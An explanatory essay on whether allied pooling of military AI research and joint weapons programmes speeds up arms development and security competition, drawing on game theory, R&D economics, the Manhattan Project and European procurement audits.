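# How international cooperation on military AI affects the speed of arms development and security competition

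## The forms of cooperation, the kinds of speed, and the two arguments

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for anything from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. Allies cooperate on it by building systems together, while rivals may negotiate limits or consider trading one technology for a promise not to pursue another. Some people argue that allies who cooperate develop military AI faster, alarm their rivals and so speed up an arms race. Others argue that cooperation between rivals can slow one down. Much of the disagreement comes from both sides using "cooperation" and "speed" loosely.

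States do not agree on where the military domain ends. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that some armies guard borders and deliver medicines while others keep strictly to defence. The uses of AI it lists include command, intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles, logistics, training and office work such as recruitment, and many of these involve no weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines a military AI system as one that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition includes a supply-routing program that an army adapts from a commercial one. Such a program is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and it is much harder to restrict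 than a missile.

### Four forms of cooperation

Pooling means that partner states combine money, researchers, data, test sites or results in military development. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States do this under AUKUS, a security partnership formed in 2021 whose "Pillar II" includes AI and autonomy. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the three countries jointly developed algorithms that look for submarines in data from their sonobuoys (floating listening devices), and ran them on an Australian patrol aircraft. In May 2026 they announced a first "signature project", which is due to deliver payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles from 2027.

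In technology sharing, one state gives another knowledge or systems that it already has. The receiver is often an ally. Sharing with a rival is stranger, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models it mathematically. In the model, the state that is behind in a technology race promises to stay away from a particular technology, and the leader rewards it by handing over some of its other discoveries. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

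A restraint agreement is a commitment between states not to develop, field or use some capability. New START, which capped US and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026, was one. Which of these activities an agreement bans matters a great deal, because laboratories can keep developing a capability if only its use is banned. Declarations of principle are a looser form of cooperation. In February 2026, 40 states endorsed one at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States and China did not endorse it.

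Finally, a transparency measure shows other states what a state has or is doing, without limiting it. Diplomats usually call such measures "confidence-building measures", which *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) describes as information-sharing arrangements that states began using in the Cold War. The term can also cover more than transparency, and UNIDIR (2023) counts verification and military constraints among the historical examples. The same document can contain both transparency, such as advance notice of an exercise, and restraint, such as a promise to keep the exercise small.

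### Three meanings of speed

Suppose that A and B are allies and C is their rival. All three want software that lets a group of small drones keep searching for warships after jamming cuts the radio link to their operators. Suppose also, for now, that C neither copies the allies nor reacts to them. The dates below are fictional.

| | A and B work apart | A and B pool |
|---|---|---|
| A can do it | year 6 | year 4 |
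| B can do it | year 10 | year 4 |
| C can do it | year 8 | year 8 |
| A's ordinary units use it | year 9 | year 10 |
| B's ordinary units use it | year 13 | year 10 |
| C's ordinary units use it | year 11 | year 11 |

Frontier speed is how soon any state first achieves a capability, and pooling brings that date forward by two years in this example. Diffusion speed is how soon other states obtain a capability that one state already has. The partnership cuts B's wait after A's success from four years to none. C still obtains the capability on the same date, but that is now four years after the first success instead of two. Fielding time runs from the start of a project to use by ordinary military units. The partnership gets the software to B's sailors three years sooner but adds a year to A's fielding time, because A must agree on a common specification with B and test on two navies' ships.

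A's lead over C has doubled in the laboratory, from two years to four, but halved at sea, from two years to one. A research director in A who thinks pooling has sped things up and an admiral who thinks it has slowed them down can both be right.

The gap between a working demonstration and a working unit can be wide for AI in particular. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that performance does not transfer between settings, so a system that passes its tests in a desert may do badly in snow. Allies face the same problem when they use each other's models and training data.

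Other kinds of cooperation affect the three speeds differently. If A and C agree never to field the software but continue their research, the frontier date doesn't change and neither of them fields it. If A gives C the navigation part, which rescue drones could also use, and C drops the part that picks out ships, navigation spreads at once while C's progress on attack stalls. Disclosure doesn't change any date by itself, but C might relax if it learns that A's drones are years from service, or hurry if it learns that A is further along than it had thought. Theft can also speed diffusion without changing the frontier date. For example, a spy in B's laboratory could bring C's date forward from year 8 to year 5.

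### The security dilemma and two games

A may regard its drones as protection for its own coast, and C may still have good reason to worry about them. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as the fact that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, drones that can find an invasion fleet can find C's ships in C's own waters.

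States are in security competition when they seek military advantage over one another because each fears what the others could do. The term "arms race" is narrower and means unusually fast, reciprocal growth in the arms of rival states. Reciprocity is harder to establish than speed, because two states may buy similar weapons for their own separate reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls this parallel modernization. Scholars disagree about whether military AI has become an arms race.

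Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that shows how such a contest looks to a participant. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built one, the country that built it would gain. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would be gone, but Britain would at least be no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

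A payoff table has a cell for that missing case. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to C. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses its numbers to set out the view, which the paper rejects, that states do best to race towards AI as capable as the best humans. The paper adds that only the ranking of the numbers matters.

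| Prisoner's dilemma | C holds back | C races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives these numbers for a race to AI far beyond human ability.

| Trust dilemma | C holds back | C races |
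|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because A can get 4 instead of 3 by racing. If C races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever C does, and the same is true of C, so both race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

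In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If A races while C holds back, A's payoff drops from 10 to 2, so A has no reason to race, and neither does C. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that stops alone drops from 1 to 0.

In the trust dilemma, A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects C to do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that C will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*, so A does better by holding back if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This threshold is low because of the payoffs chosen. If the lone racer's payoff is 9 instead of 2, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but *p* must exceed one half. If the lone racer's payoff stays at 2 but being the only one to hold back is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, *p* must exceed about 58 per cent.

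Jervis thought that this last number, how much a state loses by being exploited, contributed most to the security dilemma. The American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was in effect a disagreement about its size. Opponents believed that the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that a Soviet lead made catastrophe almost certain.

All this assumes that the states play only once. Jervis notes that if a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice. If each side would respond to any racing by racing forever, a state that breaks restraint gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Restraint can then hold if all the later rounds together matter to each state at least as much as the present one.

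Whether a contest resembles the first table or the second depends on whether a state would rather race alone than have nobody race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival complies. Katzke and Futerman prefer the trust dilemma as a model of the race to superintelligence because they think racing risks war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so that even the winner would regret it.

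Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an intermediate result. They argue that a lead may not bring lasting dominance, so they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 and the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Mutual restraint becomes a fragile equilibrium, because a state loses nothing by racing alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that either a forced race or a trust game can arise, depending partly on how bad the states think a shared disaster would be.

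### The two arguments, premise by premise

The acceleration argument concerns cooperation among allies:

- **A1.** Pooling makes the partners advance faster.
- **A2.** Rivals notice and respond.
- **A3.** The response raises the overall pace and the danger.

The restraint argument concerns cooperation between rivals:

- **R1.** Rivals prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.
- **R2.** Each can tell whether the other complies.
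- **R3.** The effort that restraint frees does not move to something unlimited.

The two are compatible. An alliance could speed up a race that a treaty would slow down.

The Australian Department of Defence says the mission of Pillar II is "to accelerate the development and delivery of advanced capabilities", so there is at least a stated aim in support of A1. But development and delivery moved in opposite directions for A in the example, so A1 can be true of one and false of the other.

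A2 requires C to do something that it would not otherwise have done, not just to notice. China's foreign ministry has noticed AUKUS. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun, whom TRT World quoted, spoke of the partnership's submarines and "other cutting-edge military technologies" and opposed anything that "exacerbates the arms race". But such a complaint is easy to make, and the response A2 describes would appear in budgets, projects and deployments.

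A3 combines a claim about pace with a claim about danger, and one can be true without the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) link the two in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that a race between the United States and China would speed up military AI and the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Danger can also grow when the pace does not change. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns of escalation risks from the undersea project itself, which would exist even if no rival built anything in response.

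R1 holds in both tables (3 beats 2, and 10 beats 1), so it is weaker than it looks. A shared preference for restraint does not make restraint stable, and much of what else is needed has to come from R2. In a trust dilemma, being able to check on C raises A's confidence above the threshold. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it lets A catch C racing and respond by racing too. Inspectors could sometimes check missiles by physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1980s treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, by contrast, "escapes easy counting".

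As for R3, if A and C both keep a promise to stop work on drones that hunt ships, C's engineers still have their salaries, computers and skills. If C moves them to software for jamming or cyberattack, which the promise does not cover, the agreement has slowed one capability and sped up another.

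## Shared research and the time to a discovery

Premise A1 is that partners who pool their efforts advance faster. We can test this for research by imagining two allied laboratories that are both trying to make drones recognise ships in fog. Each makes the discovery at a rate of 0.2 a year, no matter how long it has been trying or what the other does. A laboratory working alone therefore takes 1/0.2 = 5 years on average.

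If the two partners share results, each has the method as soon as either finds it. Because their searches are independent, their rates add to 0.4 a year, and both wait 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average, half as long as either would wait alone.

But one of the two laboratories would have succeeded after 2.5 years on average even without sharing, so sharing doesn't bring the first success forward. It removes the second laboratory's extra wait, which would have averaged another 5 years because in this example past failures don't shorten the remaining wait. Sharing therefore raises diffusion speed within the alliance and leaves frontier speed unchanged. This gives a rival a new reason to hurry if it fears facing two navies with ship-hunting drones, but not if it fears only the arrival of the first such drone.

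The gain is easily lost. It would disappear if both laboratories stopped work for 2.5 years while their governments set up the project. It would also disappear if each laboratory halved its effort because it expected the other to find the answer, assuming that half the effort means half the rate of discovery.

| | Average wait for the first discovery | Average wait for each partner |
|---|---|---|
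| Work apart | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Share results | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Stop work for 2.5 years, then share | 5 years | 5 years |
| Share, with each at half effort | 5 years | 5 years |
| Keep working for 2.5 years, then share | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |

In the third and fourth rows, the partners wait as long as they would have alone, but the alliance's first discovery comes 2.5 years later than if they had never cooperated. A finance ministry might still like the fourth row, since each country halves its annual spending without waiting longer. The last row shows that slow negotiations do little harm if the scientists keep working during them.

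All this treats a discovery as a single event. Suppose the method takes ten steps in a fixed order, and each step takes a lone laboratory six months on average, so the whole still takes five years. If two laboratories work apart, the quicker one finishes after about 4.1 years on average. If they share each step as they solve it, both finish after 2.5 years. Sharing now brings the frontier forward by about 1.6 years, because a laboratory stuck on step four can use its partner's answer. Whether pooled research moves the frontier therefore depends largely on whether the partners share unfinished work.

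### Duplication and spillovers

If the laboratories work separately, everything the slower one does after the first success is duplication. Sharing frees the slower laboratory's scientists, but this speeds up the next discovery only if the government gives them other work instead of cutting the budget.

Some duplication is also useful. The rates in the example can be added only because the laboratories succeed or fail independently. Two teams that talk every week may settle on the same wrong approach. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) describes how the wartime American programme simultaneously tried several ways of separating uranium isotopes to improve the odds that one would work.

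Whether partners work harder or less hard is a question that economists have studied mostly in companies. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two competing firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers production costs, and some of the benefit spills over to the other firm for free. If firm 1 does an amount *x*₁ of research and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost per unit falls by *x*₁ + β*x*₂, where β is between 0 and 1. The firms either choose their research separately, each for its own profit, or choose it jointly for their combined profit while still competing for customers. Each firm then does this much research:

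- separately: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Here *a* is the highest price any buyer would pay, *A* is the cost per unit before any research, *b* is how fast the price falls as output rises, and γ is how steeply the cost of research rises. The two amounts are equal when 2 − β = 1 + β, so β = 0.5. Joint decisions raise research if spillovers are above this level and lower it if they are below. For example, if *b*γ = 2, joint decisions cut each firm's research by about 40 per cent at β = 0.2 and raise it by about 78 per cent at β = 0.8.

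A firm's research affects its competitor in two ways. It lowers the competitor's costs through spillovers, and it takes away customers by lowering the firm's own costs. Firms that consider each other's profits therefore do more research when spillovers are large, because the help outweighs the harm, and less when spillovers are small.

Allied states differ from these firms because a better-armed ally usually makes a state safer. One ally's gains therefore do the other little harm, and joint decisions should raise research effort even when spillovers are small. But the harm returns where the allies' arms companies compete for exports, or where one ally wants to keep a military lead for itself. For example, Western European states with strong research of their own were reluctant to do joint work on electronic warfare and sensors for fear of losing their lead, according to *Maximising the benefits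 of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by the UK's National Audit Office.

The size of the spillover also depends on the kind of research. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that early, generic research should spill over more than applied development, because its results are harder to keep to oneself. Allies already get published methods for training AI models without any agreement, but not data recorded in combat.

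"Joint research" can mean sharing results, deciding budgets together, or both. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that when firms share their results but each sets its own research effort, technology improves less than if they had worked independently. When they also decide on effort together, the combined benefit to consumers and producers is in most cases the highest of all the arrangements compared. The half-effort row in the table is an extreme version of sharing results without agreeing on budgets. But sharing need not slow progress. In the model in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms run joint and private projects side by side, and the information they share makes both kinds more productive.

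### Free riding

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why an ally would cut its effort. Deterring a common enemy protects every member of an alliance, whoever pays for it. Each member therefore buys defence only until one more unit is no longer worth its cost to that member, and ignores what the unit is worth to its allies.

Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and Big Atlantis values defence more. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis already supplies more defence than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself. In the simplest version, Little Atlantis therefore buys none, and the alliance has exactly as much defence as Big Atlantis would have had alone. In a milder version, each ally spends part of what it saves on extra defence, so the alliance has more than either country had before allying, but less than the two had in total.

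The theory predicts that larger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members in 1964 and found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence (1 would be a perfect match). The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. But Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy, spent the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent.

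Portugal's army served NATO and also fought an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser accept that allies free ride less when their forces also bring them benefits the other allies don't share. Later economists built this into a "joint product" model, which *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993) surveys alongside the original. The newer model weakens the simple prediction about size, because a small country with its own reasons to arm may spend heavily.

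Free riding also depends on how allies divide costs. NATO paid for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots by agreed percentages, so a country that wanted more of them had to pay part of the cost, but not all of it. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to give a larger share of their income (the rank correlation was −0.54). The percentages may not fully explain this, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

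Research results are especially easy to free ride on, because a second country can use an algorithm without taking anything away from the first. Free riding should be less of a problem in a joint programme with fixed cost shares than in one where each country chooses what to fund and shares the results.

Contest theory, which studies how much competitors spend to win a prize, can be used to analyze the effect of a rival. Suppose states A, B and C compete to be first to develop a capability worth 1 to any state that obtains it, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A and B can compete separately or agree that both will have the capability if either wins.

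| | A and B spend in total | C spends | Chance that A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| A and B share results but set budgets separately | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A and B share results and set budgets jointly | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |

In the second row, A no longer gains by beating B, so its spending helps only when it takes the win from C. An extra unit of spending by A raises the allies' chance of winning by C's spending divided by the square of total spending, and A stops spending more when this equals the cost of the unit, which is 1. C stops when the allies' spending divided by the square of the total equals 1. The two sides therefore spend the same amount, 1/4 each.

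The allies' chance of beating C falls from two thirds to one half, but both are better off. Each one's expected gain, after subtracting its own spending, rises from 1/9 to 3/8 because it now benefits when its partner wins. If A and B also set their budgets jointly, their spending and their chance of winning return to exactly what they were before the alliance. The model leaves out any help the partners give each other with the research itself. Such help would improve their chances in the last two rows.

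### What British officials thought joint research was worth

According to the Audit Office's report, the British Ministry of Defence spent about £40 million a year in the late 1990s on joint research programmes with other countries, about 7 per cent of its research budget. It estimated that it received technology worth about £200 million in return. It valued the information it gained from swapping papers and holding discussions with partner countries at about £280 million a year. These exchanges were quick to arrange and cost very little, because Britain shared research it had already done for its own purposes. Most of what it learned from them was background knowledge.

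The ministry's own technical experts judged these values subjectively after the research was done, and the results depended heavily on a simple grading of how relevant each piece of work was. The ministry was planning to review the method.

Even if the valuations were right, a return of five to one would not show that the research produced results any sooner. If five countries each put £40 million into a programme and share all the results, each gets £200 million worth of research for its £40 million, but the work goes no faster than £200 million worth of research normally does.

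The return varied a lot by field. The ministry put it at 20.4 to 1 for computer applications and information processing and 7.3 to 1 for computing technologies, while every other field was below 4 to 1. These two fields are the closest to AI, but only 4.5 and 2.5 per cent of their funding went to joint programmes. With so little money involved, a few generous valuations could explain the high figures.

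The time needed to start a joint programme is better evidence about speed. The National Audit Office found that countries could take up to two years to negotiate a memorandum of understanding and another year to agree on its technical annex. If the two laboratories in the earlier example stopped work for those three years, each would wait 5.5 years on average for a discovery, longer than if it had worked alone. If they kept working, the wait would be about 3 years. The auditors also found delays in joint weapons procurement, but those have other causes.

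### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235. According to *Crucial?* (Lee 2022), people had previously assumed that it would take tons. A British government committee code-named MAUD followed up their work and concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

Ord writes that for two years the American programme did not consider a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons. A bomb using slow neutrons would have fizzled, because the heat would have driven the uranium apart before most of it could react. The British told the Americans about both the problem and the solution, but the head of the American uranium committee filed the MAUD report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United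 States in August 1941 and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Both men then argued for a much larger effort. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

This resembles the ten-step example. The bomb required many separate advances, and one partner was stuck on a step the other had solved. Sharing the answer probably led to the first bomb sooner.

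It is harder to establish how much time British help saved. Fakley writes in *The British Mission*, a short account based on the British official history, that there is "no objective way of measuring" the British contribution. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, often praised the early British work but thought the United States could have managed without it. Lee judges that the Americans would have built a bomb before Germany even without British support, though she thinks it wrong to leave the British out of the history. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the MAUD report made it considerably more likely that a bomb would be ready during the war.

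These judgements are compatible. Germany never came close to a bomb, so the Americans could have lost a year and still beaten it, but even a few months' delay would have mattered for the bomb's first use in August 1945. Britain may also have saved the Americans less than two years, despite the two-year oversight, because they might soon have noticed the problem themselves. An American scientific committee reached conclusions much like MAUD's in November 1941, but it had copies of the MAUD reports, so this is weak evidence of what it would have concluded without them.

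The partnership then almost stopped. Churchill had been slow to take up Roosevelt's offer of a joint project in October 1941, and by the time he proposed full pooling in June 1942, the Americans were ahead and no longer interested. The Americans shared little until Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec in August 1943. Fakley writes that the British were amazed when they saw what the Americans had done in the meantime. The expected cost of the American project had passed a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. So the project made huge progress while the allies were sharing least. British ideas had helped most at the start, and after that money and factories mattered more. Some later British ideas were still important, such as James Tuck's suggestion of explosive lenses, which helped compress the core of the plutonium bomb evenly.

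Cooperation also helped Britain build its own bomb after the war, even though American law by then prohibited cooperation on weapon design. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways over the previous eleven years, with each country separately solving many of the same problems.

Radar is a simpler case, because Britain handed over a finished invention. In September 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard took the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, to Washington. Physics Today's *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* credits the mission with creating a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons earlier, according to IEEE AESS's *The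 History Column* (2019), but nobody had developed them further. The mission mainly got the device to a country with the engineers and factories to use it.

Both cases come from a world war, when allies have the least reason to free ride. Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for such periods and point out that Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. Allies who share military AI research in peacetime will be more tempted to leave the spending to someone else.

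## Cost and delay in joint weapons programmes

Two allies that build a weapon together have to agree on what it should do, which companies will make it, how many each country will buy and when to pay. By contrast, they can share a research result without either giving anything up. Premise A1, that pooling makes partners advance faster, is therefore harder to defend for weapons than for research. Most of the evidence comes from European aircraft, missiles and warships, and little of it concerns AI.

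In 1999 the National Audit Office sent a questionnaire to the managers of all the joint equipment programmes in which Britain took part. The 36 procurement programmes were delayed by an average of 28 months, and the managers attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. Only 12 of the managers blamed cooperation for any of their programme's delay. If the 11-month average covers all 36 programmes, cooperation delayed those 12 by an average of nearly three years.

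Slippage is the gap between a programme's plan and its progress, so these figures don't show whether a country working alone would have finished sooner. A programme that allowed three extra years for negotiations and kept to its plan would show no slippage. The managers may also have found it easier to blame foreign partners than themselves.

### Where the time went

Much of the delay came from waiting for governments. Seven programmes lost a total of 110 months while partners decided whether to continue to the next phase or looked for the money to do so. Medium Range TRIGAT, an anti-tank missile, lost two years because the partner countries underestimated how long it would take to agree on management and industrial arrangements and to get approval at home. Britain later committed to production, but its partners did not, and Britain withdrew.

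Six programmes lost another 78 months because of the way their companies were organised. For the Common New Generation Frigate, British, French and Italian firms set up a joint company to supply the ship's air-defence missiles. It existed only for this project and struggled to act as a main contractor, which caused 19 months of delay. A second joint company was responsible for the ship itself. The British ministry doubted that this company could deliver, and Britain left that part of the programme and built its own destroyer, the Type 45.

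A partner that cuts its order or withdraws can delay a joint programme for the others. In 1993 Germany cut its order for COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, from 28 systems to 5. This would have raised the production cost of each radar by 25 per cent, which none of the partners could afford. Bringing the cost down and obtaining new approvals took 42 months. An anti-tank mine programme fell 18 months behind when first France and then Germany pulled out.

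Agreeing on a common design is slow even when it goes well. The countries building the Eurofighter combat aircraft took a year to agree on how it should perform, and three more to decide which parts could use existing designs. Two other projects, a NATO frigate and a short-range air-to-air missile, set aside no time for this second step. Both collapsed when fundamental differences emerged.

### Work-share rules

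Many of these negotiations are about jobs. Under a principle called *juste retour* ("fair return"), each country's industry receives work worth as much as the country pays in. Heuninckx's *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (2008) cites estimates that this practice can add 33 to 100 per cent to a programme's cost.

*Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) describes how the rule worked in practice. A British company bid to develop the flight control system alone and met the technical requirements at a far lower price, but the work went to a consortium. Factories in three other countries made parts of the pilot's head-up display from British drawings and sent them to Britain for assembly. When a foreign component failed its test there, the British company had to return it to its maker for repair and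 then retest it.

The partners also needed many meetings. In one year their companies planned 585 and held 796, and up to 60 people attended some committees, all looking for consensus. Matthews and Al-Saadi report an estimate that finalising contracts for a new capability can take up to two years before development starts, so that seven years pass between the idea and its installation in the aircraft.

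Changes in orders reopen the division of work. When Germany cut its order for the Tornado, an earlier joint aircraft, by 98, Britain's share of the work rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent, and the partners had to reallocate tasks. OCCAR, an organisation that France, Germany, Italy and Britain set up to manage joint programmes, applies a looser version of the rule, balancing work against payments across all its programmes instead of within each one. A country that gets little work on a missile can make up for it on a transport aircraft, so the partners have more freedom to choose the best company for each job.

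### The square-root rule

According to a well-known rule of thumb, development costs √*n* times as much in a joint programme with *n* partners as in a national one. By a less familiar rule, it takes ∛*n* times as long. By these rules, a weapon that one country could develop in ten years would take two countries 12.6 years and cost 41 per cent more in total. Four countries would take 15.9 years and pay twice as much in total as one country.

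The origin of the rules gives little reason for confidence in them. Matthews and Al-Saadi trace both to a French official named Delpeche, writing in 1976, and call the cost rule "back-of-an-envelope". Heuninckx instead attributes the cost rule to empirical studies, citing a 1980 report from RAND, an American research institute, that also mentioned other possible formulas.

The National Audit Office found five programmes for which officials had estimated the cost of both a joint and a national version. In the table, 100 is the estimated cost of developing the weapon nationally.

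| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint cost | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin Mark 1 helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| Tornado | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The forecasts fit the rule remarkably well, perhaps too well. Officials made them when they approved the programmes, and nobody built the national versions. Some officials may have known the rule and used it, in which case the later estimates would not be independent evidence for it. Three of the five programmes went on to exceed their estimates. The auditors had only five cases, and only one involved four partners.

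Cooperation seems to have raised costs less once work was under way. Joint development programmes had overrun their budgets by a net £1.3 billion, of which managers attributed £145 million, or about 11 per cent, to cooperation, although the auditors' text gives the share as 2 per cent. Most of the £145 million came from redefining the Eurofighter to meet German worries about cost. The original estimates apparently already included the extra expense of having partners.

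A joint programme can cost more in total than a national one and still be cheaper for each member. If the partners share the bill equally, under the rule each of *n* partners pays 1/√*n* of the national cost, or about 71 per cent with two partners and 50 per cent with four. Britain's share of Eurofighter development was about a third, so by the estimate in the table it expected to pay roughly 65 per cent of what a national aircraft would have cost.

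In principle, the partners could use this saving to go faster. Suppose two countries can each spend £100 million a year on a weapon that would cost £1 billion to develop alone. Each would need ten years by itself. Together they could spend £200 million a year and cover the joint cost of £1.41 billion in about seven years. If the programme instead takes the 12.6 years that the cube-root rule predicts, each country spends less, about £56 million a year, but gets the weapon 2.6 years later than it would have alone.

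Heuninckx thinks European states cooperate mainly because most of them cannot afford to develop complex weapons alone and would otherwise have to buy American ones. Cooperation can therefore give a small country a weapon years earlier than it could have built one, while delaying a larger partner that could have developed it alone.

### Do more partners make development slower?

In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) tested the common belief that joint projects become inefficient once they have more than two partners. They measured efficiency by development time and found no evidence that additional partners lengthened it. A regression on a small sample of projects gave a similar result, as did a comparison of Boeing with Airbus, which grew out of a European consortium.

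Hartley and Braddon acknowledge that problems with the data made the hypothesis hard to test, and a small sample could easily miss a real effect. By the cube-root rule, our ten-year weapon takes 3.3 years longer with four partners than with two. Suppose development times also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of four years. A study would then need about two dozen two-partner programmes and as many four-partner ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By one count that Heuninckx cites, European countries launched only 24 joint aircraft and helicopter programmes between the Second World War and the end of the century. The Airbus comparison adds cases, but airliners are an imperfect guide to weapons because governments don't have to agree on a military specification for them.

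Heuninckx reviewed earlier research and concluded that development takes only marginally longer in joint programmes than in national ones, if at all, and that the long delays come before the launch and between phases. Heuninckx worked for OCCAR at the time and so had an interest in the conclusion. In *Sovereignty and Collaboration*, Davies (2016) examined 58 large British projects from 1999 to 2013, worth £90 billion, and found that technical difficulty was the main cause of cost and schedule problems in both national and joint projects. Davies warns that the sample is too limited for statistically significant conclusions and consists of Britain's most complex and expensive projects.

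The census and Hartley and Braddon's result can both be right, because they measure different things. The managers estimated how much delay cooperation had caused, much of it from waiting for approvals and funding. Hartley and Braddon asked whether development takes longer with more partners. Having any foreign partner might add a year, for example, while a third or fourth adds little.

Partners may also prevent some delays, which a manager would have trouble seeing. Heuninckx notes that governments find it easier to cancel a national programme than to abandon a joint one, because their partners press them to stay. If cooperation adds 11 months of negotiations to a project but prevents a year-long budget freeze, the project finishes a month sooner than it would have alone, yet its manager will still report an 11-month delay.

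Leaving out failed projects creates a bias in the other direction. The NATO frigate project never produced a finished joint ship, so it has no development time to include in a regression. If having more partners makes a project more likely to collapse, a study of only completed projects will make large partnerships look faster than they are.

### Joint combat aircraft in 2026

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain later joined. On 8 June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the fighter at its centre because, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), Dassault and Airbus could not agree on how to build it together. The head of Dassault had insisted that his firm could build the aircraft alone and opposed managing it jointly. Two mediators appointed in March failed to resolve the dispute. The companies had shaken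 hands on the project eight years earlier, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*.

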